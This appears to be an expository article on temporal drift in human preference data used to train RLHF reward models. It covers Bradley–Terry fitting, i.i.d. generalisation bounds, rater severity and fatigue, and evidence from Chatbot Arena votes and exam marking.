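# Temporal drift in preference data collected over months of annotation

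## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what drift means

Preference data record people's judgements about which of two AI responses is better. Chatbot developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method with three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow requests, trains a reward model on preference data to give each response a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

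Collecting enough judgements takes weeks or months. Temporal drift is a change during that time in the distribution the judgements come from. The raters may see different responses, the project may hire different raters, or the same raters may judge differently than they did at the start. Language models now produce many preference labels, but Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

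### From one comparison to a campaign

In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, raters wrote the prompts themselves, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare two summaries of a Reddit post and state their confidence on a 9-point scale. They usually collected one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. When two raters labeled the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, so labels are noisy even without drift.

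A complete record of a comparison includes the prompt, the two responses, the rater, the date, the version of the guidelines in force, and the label. Few datasets keep all of these. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026) note that dates are often available and rater identities only sometimes, while workload, breaks and time on task are usually missing.

A campaign is the period over which one project collects comparisons, usually in batches. Meta collected weekly and ended with about 1.4 million comparisons. Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract, worth about $500,000, in which buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the late ones. Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters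 from a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, sent them large batches, and dismissed the weakest performers. They trained each new reward model on every label collected so far. This pooling makes drift a problem for the reward model, because labels from the first and last weeks go into the same average.

### Scores from choices

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response is the logistic function of the difference between two scores:

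P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. Developers fit r by minimising the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and if the rater picks B, it is 1.31. Over many raters who see the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the share who picked A. A share of 73% therefore leads to a fitted difference of about 1, and a share of 50% to a difference of 0. Because predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. Scores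 of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give a predicted chance of 0.73.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It adds that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise, and disagreement about values. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for any of these factors, so any effect they have on the labels ends up in the scores.

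### The standard guarantee

A developer wants the reward model to be right about comparisons that nobody has made yet. The standard argument for expecting this assumes that the n training comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every comparison comes from the same probability distribution over prompts, responses and labels. "Independent" means that, if that distribution is known, knowing some of the comparisons gives no further information about the others.

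Theoretical work on reward models generally assumes that comparisons are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on preference error for data "drawn i.i.d. from an unknown distribution". *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) models the data as a prompt, then a pair of responses, then an outcome, without including the rater or the date. The sampling error in its result shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons.

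Let the error of a reward model be the share of comparisons in which it fails to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the guarantee in its textbook form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every candidate model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + 2Rₙ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best candidate could fit labels set by coin flips. A very flexible family of models has a large Rₙ. The last term depends only on n and the chosen confidence level. With δ = 0.05, it is about 0.012 for 10,000 comparisons and about 0.0012 for a million. For networks the size of modern reward models, the known bounds on Rₙ are mostly too loose to give useful numbers, so the formula is useful here for its structure.

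The proof uses both halves of the assumption, identical distribution and independence. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) describes the usual device, a "ghost sample", which is an imaginary second set of n records with the same distribution as the real ones, independent of them and of each other. The expected error on the ghost sample is the true error, so it is enough to bound the difference between the errors on the two samples. Swapping the i-th real record with the i-th ghost record leaves all probabilities unchanged. Because the records are independent, a separate coin flip can decide each swap, and these are the coin flips in the definition of Rₙ. The last term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one record changes the training error by at most 1/n, and when the records are independent, these small changes mostly cancel, leaving a total of order 1/√n.

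Identical distribution has the narrower role of determining which error the proof bounds. If the records are independent but each comes from its own distribution, the proof still works when the i-th ghost record is given the distribution of the i-th real record. The left-hand side is then the average error over all the distributions in the campaign, which equals the error on the next comparison only if that comparison resembles the whole campaign. If independence fails instead, the true error is still the right target, but the 1/√n rate is too optimistic.

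### Drift without dependence, dependence without drift

Comparisons are dependent when one carries information about another, which can happen without any drift. Suppose a project draws 50 raters at random from a large population and has each label 4,000 randomly chosen pairs. All 200,000 records have the same distribution, that of a random member of the population judging a random pair. But they are far from independent, because a rater who favoured long answers in their first hundred records will probably favour them in the next 3,900.

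Survey statisticians measure this loss with the Kish design effect. If each rater supplies m records, and two records from the same rater have correlation ρ, then n records have an effective sample size of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), meaning they give the same precision as that many independent records. With ρ = 0.05, the 200,000 records have an effective sample size of just under 1,000. More work from the same 50 people barely changes this figure, which can never exceed 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to raters who share a vendor. In their illustrative example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with ρ = 0.1, count as about 48 independent raters. The two authors add that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

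A project might use each rater for only one comparison, draw raters and pairs afresh each time, and change its guideline halfway through from favouring the fuller answer to favouring the shorter of two correct answers. The labels are then independent of one another given their dates. But a pair that raters split 73 to 27 under the old guideline might split 50 to 50 under the new one. A reward model trained on both halves fits the pooled share of 61.5%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.47. This is wrong for both guidelines, since the old one implies a difference of about 1 and the new one a difference of 0. Collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 0.47 more precise.

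Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk generalize this. If a fraction f of the labels comes from conditions that shift the preference probability by d, the pooled probability shifts by f × d, regardless of the correlation among raters. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from conditions that shift the probability by 15 percentage points, the pooled probability shifts by 3 points at any sample size.

Actual campaigns probably contain both, and the border between them is less sharp than these examples suggest. If raters' strictness wanders slowly around a fixed level, the sequence of comparisons can be stationary, meaning that its joint distribution stays the same when the whole sequence is shifted in time. Yet strictness may rise steadily over a single month, and someone with only that month of data cannot tell the rise from a lasting change. A longer record would help, but each campaign happens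 only once.

Learning theory treats dependence between examples and drift in their distribution as separate problems. Theory for dependent data usually assumes mixing, meaning that events far apart in a sequence are nearly independent. Theory for drifting data needs a measure of distance between periods. One such measure is the discrepancy, the largest gap, over all candidate models, between a model's average error on the training periods and its error in the target period.

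### What is compared, who judges, and how

Drift can enter a campaign in three places. Write "pair" for a prompt with its two responses. The distribution of comparisons at time t is then a product:

Pₜ(pair, rater, label) = Pₜ(pair) × Pₜ(rater | pair) × Pₜ(label | pair, rater)

The first factor is the set of responses that raters compare, which changes in almost any long campaign because the language model under training supplies them. The change can be fast. Stiennon and colleagues trained their first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, which involved only human-written summaries and the output of one early model. They trained their second on 41,914, of which about a quarter were the original comparisons. They had no systematic plan for which models to sample, whereas Meta changed the pairs deliberately. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on responses unlike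 those in its training data, so Meta gathered new comparisons using the latest version of the chat model before each round of tuning.

The second factor is who judges the comparisons. The group of annotators changes all at once when the vendor changes, and gradually through ordinary hiring and the dismissal of weak performers.

Rater learning, fatigue and guideline revision all affect the third factor, how a given person judges a given pair. Stiennon and colleagues use "labeler drift" to mean a gradual shift in raters' criteria as new people join and existing raters gain practice. The term therefore covers changes in both who judges and how they judge, which call for different remedies.

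In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model lapses of attention by supposing that a rater judges a comparison carefully with probability q and otherwise picks at random. If careful raters would prefer A with probability p, the observed share choosing A is qp + (1 − q)/2. If p is 0.8 and tiredness lowers q from 0.9 to 0.7, the observed share falls from 0.77 to 0.71, and the fitted score difference falls from 1.21 to 0.90. In this model, fatigue shrinks score differences but never reverses a preference, whereas a new guideline can reverse one. Lambert lists whether repetitive labelling changes people's preferences themselves as an open question. If it does, the model misses part of the effect.

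A single event can change several factors at once. Because Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, a new group of raters would also have meant new pairs. When a tired rater stops early, someone else judges the rest of that evening's pairs.

A standard reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that the standard training objective drops the rater's identity. It also drops the date. The model is left to estimate the chance that whoever is judging at time t prefers y₁ to y₂.

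If only the pairs being compared change, the probability that raters prefer one response to the other stays the same for any given pair. Old labels are still accurate, though they may cover responses that the current language model no longer writes. If the raters or their way of judging change, the same pair can have one preference probability in March and another in June, and no score that depends only on the prompt and response can match both.

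### Shuffling and random test sets

Developers commonly shuffle the records before training. Otherwise, the optimiser would process the most recent batches last and fit them most closely. Shuffling does not remove drift or dependence, because training error is an average over records and does not depend on their order. In the first example above, each of the 50 raters still supplies 4,000 records. In the second, half the labels still follow the old guideline.

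Shuffling makes the data look i.i.d. because every position in the file then has the same distribution, a mixture of the campaign's periods weighted by their share of the records. Next month's comparisons will come from that month's distribution, which may differ from the mixture.

A random test set has the same limitation. Bandeira and colleagues give the usual advice to set aside part of the data, perhaps 20%, and use it once, at the end, for an unbiased estimate of performance. The estimate is unbiased only for the distribution that the test records came from. Suppose a campaign collects the same number of comparisons each month for ten months, and a reward model agrees with the raters on 70% of comparisons from the first nine months but 60% from the tenth, after a guideline change. Its agreement on a random test set will be about 69%. If the eleventh month resembles the tenth, its agreement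 on new comparisons will be about 60%.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and combined them into one test set per domain. On the combined helpfulness set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters 63.2% of the time. Early batches count about as much as the most recent ones in that figure, so it is a fair summary of the whole campaign but only indirect evidence of how often the model would have agreed with raters on the next batch.

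Dependence between records can also distort a random test set. A random split puts records from the same rater on both sides, so the test partly measures how well the reward model has fitted those particular people. Raj avoids this by using PRISM, a public dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people, with a stable identifier for each. He trains on 1,113 raters and tests on 278 others, and the reward model's predictions match their choices in 64.00% of comparisons. A split by rater measures performance on new people, but both groups can still come from the same months. To measure performance on new dates, every test comparison must be later than every training comparison, which requires a date on every record.

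## Standards that rise with experience

Practice can change a rater in three ways. A rater may reach the same verdicts faster. They may notice more flaws, such as an invented citation that they would have missed in their first week. Or they may raise their standard, the quality a response must reach before they accept it, and reject an answer they would once have accepted despite seeing its flaws. Noticing more flaws lowers the quality that the rater perceives but leaves the standard unchanged.

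As annotators gain experience, they can become faster, raise their standards, and notice more flaws, all at the same time. These changes affect a reward model differently. Working faster does not by itself change any labels. A higher standard changes verdicts on whether a response is good enough, but not necessarily which of two responses an annotator chooses. Noticing more flaws can change that choice.

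### Faster work on questions with right answers

The clearest evidence on speed comes from image labelling. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for three to nine months. Some described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about them, and some checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. Hata and colleagues expected tiredness and corner-cutting to lower the quality of the work, but found almost no change.

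Raters who checked answers took 4.5 seconds per check at first and less than 3.4 seconds by the end, a reduction of about 25%. Among those who completed at least 100 batches of checks, agreement with the majority verdict rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. A rater's accuracy on their first five batches of questions and answers predicted their final accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

Agreement with the majority would miss a change in standards that all raters shared. Hata and colleagues ran a better check by sending 15,000 descriptions and answers to new raters six months after the original collection. The new majority verdict matched the old one 99.3% of the time.

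An experiment with 1,134 raters tested whether raters work only as carefully as they must. Raters in some groups had to get 96% of recent test questions right for their work to be accepted, while raters in other groups needed only 70%. The stricter requirement didn't change how well people worked, as average accuracy was between 93% and 96% in every group. It did change who stayed. Of the 267 raters who faced the 96% requirement and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

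These results are reassuring about tasks with right answers, such as checking whether the zebras in a photograph have stripes. But a rater's judgment of whether a chatbot's answer is good enough might change with what the rater has seen since.

### What cancels in a comparison

Researchers on exam marking usually model strictness as a number to subtract. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, starts from a model in which the odds that a rater gives an essay the higher of two adjacent marks depend on

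θ − β − d

Here θ is the writer's ability, β is this rater's severity at this time, and d is the difficulty of the step from the lower mark to the higher one. When β rises, every essay the rater marks in that period tends to get a lower mark.

In a comparison, the same rater judges both responses at the same time. Suppose they judge each one by how far its score exceeds their current standard, s(t). Then

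P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ([r(x, y₁) − s(t)] − [r(x, y₂) − s(t)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

An annotator's standard doesn't affect the chance of choosing one response over another, because it shifts both scores equally. If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, raising the standard from 0 to 1 makes B unacceptable but leaves the chance of choosing A at 0.73.

This works only if the standard moves by the same amount for both responses. Suppose instead that the rater's judgement is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length, and that the weights change with time:

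P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w_acc(t) × Δaccuracy + w_len(t) × Δlength)

Each Δ is the difference between the two responses on a feature, so changing a feature's weight affects the choice unless the responses are equal on that feature. If response A is one unit more accurate than response B but one unit shorter, a novice who weights accuracy at 0.8 and length at 1.2 chooses A 40% of the time. If experience swaps the two weights, the same person chooses A 60% of the time.

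If all the weights grow by the same factor, no preference reverses, but choices become more consistent. Doubling every weight turns a score difference of 1 into 2 and raises the chance of choosing the better response from 0.73 to 0.88.

When raters learn to notice more flaws, the effect on their preferences is more like giving those flaws more weight than like raising their standard for every answer. Suppose a novice scores a fluent answer at 2.0 and a plain one at 1.5, and prefers the fluent answer 62% of the time. The fluent answer contains two factual errors that the novice overlooks. An experienced rater sees them and takes off half a point for each, which lowers the fluent answer's score to 1.0 and the chance of choosing it to 38%. If each answer had contained one hidden error, both scores would have fallen by half a point and the preference would have stayed at 62%.

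Labels that describe more than the direction of a preference also depend on cut-offs, and these do not cancel. A rater might mark "significantly better" when they perceive a difference larger than a cut-off c. If A scores 1 higher than the other response, with the usual logistic noise, they use the label for A 50% of the time when c is 1 and 38% of the time when c is 1.5, even though their preference between the responses is the same. If c rises over the months of annotation, a developer who trains the reward model to put a wider gap between "significantly better" pairs would teach it different gaps from early and late labels.

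"Both are bad" is a verdict on the responses against the standard. In the notation of Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the rater gives it when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

where q₁ and q₂ are the perceived qualities of the two responses and r, in this formula only, is the standard. Raising r produces more of these verdicts even if nobody's preference between responses changes.

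Letting raters reject both responses also weakens the cancellation argument for the choices that remain. Suppose the stronger of two models wins 60 of 100 comparisons on easy prompts and 80 of 100 on hard ones, or 70% overall. Raters' standards then rise, and they mark half of the hard comparisons "both are bad," which removes wins and losses in proportion. The stronger model now wins 100 of the remaining 150, or 67%. Its share has fallen even though no rater has changed their mind about which answer is better. More generally, Chen and colleagues point out that the share stays constant only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain. Forcing a choice on every pair avoids the problem.

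### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research organisation LMSYS ran at the time, collected both kinds of verdict with a single vote. A visitor wrote a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and clicked one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote.

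Chen and colleagues used votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes in which neither model could change, because each was a fixed, dated version published by its vendor or had public weights. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which can point to different versions over time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairings of models. The answers varied within each pairing, since each vote involved a new prompt or at least a new conversation. The regression gave every pairing its own baseline, so showing weaker models later on could not by itself produce a trend.

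Within the same pairing, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. From January to August 2024, when traffic was highest, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

Most pairings did not last long enough to show the whole change. Half of the votes concern pairings that raters judged over 2.1 months or less, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Fourteen pairings had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The late votes came about five months after the early ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, calculated without fitting a regression.

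The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, whose share fell by 1.62 points a month while the share of ties hardly moved. To see whether the choices themselves changed, Chen and colleagues computed Bradley–Terry ratings for every model over the whole period and measured how often the higher-rated model won. In the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, it won 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month and a 95% interval for the total change of −1.9 to +1.9 points. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months.

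The cancellation argument predicts this result if raters mainly raised their standards. The result is weaker evidence that they kept the same weights on accuracy, length and other features. If raters came to dislike long answers, the stronger model would do better in pairings where it wrote less and worse where it wrote more, and the pooled share could stay flat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes in individual pairings may not show up in the pooled figure. The log includes the length of every answer, so researchers could test directly whether the weight on length changed.

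During 2023, by contrast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4 and 6 points below that level. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2023 figures come from a small set of early models and about 59,000 decisive votes, compared with 587,000 in 2024. Less attentive raters or the removal of hard comparisons, described above, could have caused it. Such a fall would matter for a reward model because it shrinks the fitted score differences. The evidence for stable choices therefore covers only 2024 of the sixteen months.

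### The same people and the newcomers

"Both are bad" votes could become more common because harsher raters replaced milder ones, even if no individual changed. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each rater with themselves. Among the 24,508 rater identifiers that appear over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. These are 6% of identifiers but account for 29% of the votes. A stricter test compares votes from the same identifier on the same pairing more than a month apart. Based on 11,642 votes, it shows a rise of 2.30 points a month, with a wider margin of error.

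Newcomers also became more likely to vote "both are bad." For a given pairing, the chance of that verdict on a rater's first recorded vote rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. It was 11.6 points higher for raters who arrived in August 2024 than for those who arrived in May 2023. Practice on the site cannot explain this, because these raters had no earlier votes on record.

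Chen and colleagues explain it with adaptation-level theory, the psychological theory that people judge things against a standard formed by their past experience. Better chatbots appeared every few months between 2023 and 2024, and people could use them anywhere, so ordinary use had already raised later newcomers' expectations by the time they reached the site. The platform-wide figures fit this account. A model from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

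Seeing a single strong answer did not make raters harsher right afterward. The authors could check this because the site chose the models at random from a changing schedule. Within each rater's own votes, verdicts were slightly milder when the previous vote had included a strong model.

If paid raters respond in the same way, a labelling project cannot restore the standard of its first month by hiring people who are new to the task. Practice may still raise standards somewhat. Within the same calendar month, votes that came after at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". But this compares different people, and those who return ten times may have been harsher from the start. Within the same identifier, adjusting for the number of earlier votes lowers the monthly rise from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so most of the rise is associated with the date rather than with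 practice.

The identifiers are the weak point of these tests because LMSYS derived them from network addresses. A family or an office may share one address, and one person may use several. Part of the rise within an identifier may therefore come from new people using an old address, and some apparent newcomers may be experienced raters on a new connection. These errors make it harder to separate individual change from turnover, but they cannot by themselves create a rise for the whole group.

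### Prompts, settings and the voting page

Arena's raters wrote their own prompts, and they may have asked harder questions as they learned what the models could do. The models' operators may have changed settings such as the maximum answer length. LMSYS also edited the voting page 56 times during the period. Each of these could produce more rejections without any change in how people judge. The table gives Chen and colleagues' estimates after they adjusted for such changes or restricted the data.

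| Votes in the analysis | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Average share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 | 17.1 |
| Adjusting for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 | 17.1 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 13.0 |
| Two models with public weights | 2.12 | 23.2 |
| Two models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9 |
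| Pairings judged over at least six months | 1.10 | 12.4 |
| Trend within periods between major page changes | 2.61 | 17.1 |
| Trend within periods between any page changes | 1.03 | 17.1 |

The smaller estimates for easy prompts and stable models come partly from lower starting points. In each of the five restricted samples, the monthly rise is between 9% and 11% of the average share, about the same proportion as in the full data. The exact size of the rise is uncertain. The last two rows use the same votes and differ only in how finely they divide the period, yet one estimate is two and a half times the other.

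Changes in the prompts are the hardest explanation to exclude, because the log contains no prompt text. Chen and colleagues had each prompt's language and length, flags for code and mathematics, and seven tags for features such as complexity and creativity, which a language model assigned afterwards using the same criteria for every prompt. These measures explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pairing, so they could miss much of what affects votes. In a standard sensitivity calculation, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to be 36 times as important as the measured ones to remove the trend. That figure assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain under 3% of the variation. If a complete description could explain 23%, unmeasured features would only have to be as important as the measured ones to remove the trend.

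The best substitute for identical prompts is a set marked in the log as recurring often. The estimate for that set is 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so it does not differ reliably from zero.

Operators may also have changed how they ran the models. Of 40 models checked, only eight gave answers of stable length. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 grew by 5.9% a month, after adjustment for the opponent, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. Since that model's weights were fixed, either the settings or some other feature of the prompts must have changed. The eight stable models also showed the rise, so changes in how models were run are unlikely to explain the whole trend, though some changes of settings would not show up in answer length.

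The rise is also too widespread to come from a cause specific to one model. Of the 18 models with enough votes for a separate estimate, 17 show a significant rise, and subtracting the monthly changes in other models' pairings removes most of it. Something common to the whole site was therefore changing, most plausibly the raters. The main alternative is the prompts, which the same people wrote.

### A higher standard or closer scrutiny

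Even if the raters did change, their votes do not show whether they raised their standards or began noticing more flaws. Suppose a rater perceives the better of two answers as worth 6 on some scale and has a standard of 5, so they accept it. Months later, they reject a similar answer by pressing "both are bad". Their standard may have risen to 7, or it may still be 5 and they now notice a flaw that lowers the answer's perceived quality to 4. Chen and colleagues state that their data cannot separate these two explanations, and they use "pickier" for both.

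The difference matters for a reward model because a higher standard applied to both responses does not change which one the rater prefers, while closer scrutiny can reverse the preference if it reveals more serious flaws in one than in the other. The flat share of wins in 2024 gives some support to the explanation that standards rose. If weaker models had more hidden flaws, raters who looked more closely should have chosen the stronger model more often, and they did not. But closer scrutiny might also have exposed flaws in confident, polished answers from strong models, and the two effects could have offset each other.

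Chen and colleagues suggest giving raters answers with planted errors, which would help to show whether they have become better at finding flaws or stricter about accepting answers. If experienced raters detect more of the errors than they did at first, their scrutiny has improved. If they detect the same errors but accept fewer answers, their standard has risen. Chen and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which people see stronger or weaker models and then judge the same saved answers. This would help to separate the effect of exposure to better AI from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The existing Arena votes cannot separate them because the average strength of the models rose almost in a straight line with the calendar, with a correlation of 0.99.

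### Severity in exam marking

Exam boards have faced the same problem for much longer. Examiners mark each essay by itself, so a higher standard does not cancel out and leads to lower marks. Park (2011) reviews this research in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*. In one of the best-known studies, Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who marked the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, and estimated each rater's severity separately for each day. Severity differed between raters, and also significantly from day to day for the same rater.

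Longer studies found that estimates of raters' severity go out of date. Park reports that Harik and colleagues (2009) corrected marks in a clinical skills exam for each rater's estimated severity. The correction worked within one or two months, but after five or six months it was ineffective and could make the marks worse. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, which covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014, likewise found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable from one year to the next.

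Raters can change in ways other than severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined the marking of the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American pupils take for university credit. Some raters became more or less accurate as the marking went on. Others changed how they used particular marks on the scale, much as a rater of chatbot answers might change their use of "significantly better".

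Park used simulations to find which changes in raters most reduced the accuracy of a statistical model that combines several raters' marks. The model represents each rater by a set of cut-offs between marks and a measure of how well they tell good essays from poor ones. Making raters stricter or more lenient by shifting their cut-offs had little effect on how accurately the model classified essays. Changing their ability to tell essays apart had a larger effect. This is because, much as in the cancellation argument, a model that estimates each rater's cut-offs can allow for strictness but cannot recover distinctions the rater did not make.

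None of this shows that examiners generally become stricter with experience. *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment* reports that teachers with four to six years of rating experience were the most severe group and those with none were the most lenient. The gap was 0.23 logits, the unit of θ and β in such models. If a rater from the lenient group were equally likely to give either of two adjacent marks, a rater from the severe group would give the higher one about 44% of the time. But the study compared different people, so it does not show that any of them became stricter.

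Large testing programmes that track marks over time find small average changes. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, reports that raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a pupil's result was less than one point on scales that span more than 400. The company has an interest in finding its scoring stable, but the academic work also found changes in both directions.

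*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), by a researcher at the same company, covers 644,670 marks that 1,329 raters gave to answers with an agreed correct mark. Individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day, but the group's accuracy did not change over time, and more experienced raters were no more accurate. The study measured the size of a rater's error but not its direction, so it would miss a shift from marking one point too high to marking one point too low.

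Examiners learn from a written marking scheme and sample answers, and supervisors check their marks against expert marks throughout. Individual examiners still drift, but in different directions, so much of the drift averages out over a large group. Arena's raters had no marking scheme and all saw the same chatbots improve, so their standards could rise together, and averaging over more raters would not remove that shared rise. Paid preference labelling has guidelines and supervision, as exam marking does, but its raters use the same improving chatbots as everyone else. Their labels on whether an answer is acceptable may therefore show both individual drift and a shared rise in standards.

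## Fatigue and answers that do not repeat

Raters sometimes give a different answer when they see the same comparison again. One possible reason is fatigue, in which raters take less care over time and their answers depend less on what the responses contain. Another is random inconsistency, which has no trend. A rater who finds two responses almost equally good may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday while paying full attention both days. A rater may also come to a different view while taking as much care as before.

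A developer would want to give less weight to answers from tired annotators, can tolerate random answers, and may want the reward model to reflect an annotator's change of mind. A single label isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

### What each does to the fitted scores

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random inconsistency. If a rater chooses response A with probability p each time, two answers to the same comparison match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8 this is 68%, so a rater whose preferences never change still contradicts themselves on about a third of repeats. The fitted score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 is correct despite these contradictions.

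Fatigue makes the fit wrong because it changes p. In the model of attention lapses by Liu, Wang and colleagues, random picks shrink score differences without reversing them, and large differences shrink most. Suppose tired raters judge 80% of comparisons carefully and pick at random in the rest. If careful raters would choose A 60% of the time, the fitted difference falls by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. If they would choose A 95% of the time, it falls by more than a third, from 2.94 to 1.82. A's share cannot exceed 90% however much better A is, so the fitted difference cannot exceed 2.20.

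Random answers can also distort comparisons between periods. If raters are tired in the months when they judge a new model's responses, the reward model will underestimate how much better those responses are.

A tired rater may use a shortcut, such as picking the longer response. Suppose raters judge 80% of comparisons carefully and pick the longer response in the other 20%. If careful judgments would split evenly between longer and shorter responses, the longer response wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the time, and the fitted difference is 0.41 instead of 0. With 100 such comparisons, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 50% to 70%, so the bias is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000, the interval narrows to 59% to 61%, but the estimate is no closer to 50%.

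A shortcut can also reverse a preference. If raters use a shortcut that always picks the longer response in 20% of comparisons, and careful raters would choose the shorter one 60% of the time, the shorter response's observed share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and the reward model scores the longer response higher. At this shortcut rate, the reversal happens whenever careful raters would choose the shorter response between 50% and 62.5% of the time.

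A considered change of mind can look like random answering once a developer pools the labels. Suppose a rater chooses A 80% of the time in March and 20% of the time in June. With equal numbers of labels from each month, the pooled share is 50% and the fitted difference is 0, as if the rater had flipped a coin each time. The developer could tell the two apart by repeating comparisons. Coin flips would match half the time at any interval, but this rater's answers would match 68% of the time within a month and 32% of the time between March and June.

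### Lapses within a session

Tasks with known answers show most directly whether raters become careless. For CIFAR-10H, a public dataset, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each rater's accuracy on the first 100 photographs and the last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for only 18 raters, or 0.7%.

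Chance explains few of these declines. If all 2,571 raters had been 95% accurate throughout, only one or two would have declined that much by chance. But the analysis counted only declines. Counting the raters who improved by more than 10 points would show how far the declines exceed ordinary variation.

Accuracy changed differently from rater to rater. One rater was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then declined sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy between the 100th and 120th photographs and then recovered fully. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. Other raters remained accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs did not cause these declines. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, easy questions meant to catch people who are not reading, but ten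 checks spread over a session can easily miss a lapse of 20 photographs.

Specialists show similar patterns in harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also cite an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts became less similar to the final reports as the day went on. The similarity recovered somewhat around midday, though less so toward the end of the week.

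There is little evidence from preference labelling itself. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose between two responses, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used a format the paper proposes. Each group had five raters, so differences between raters could explain the differences between formats.

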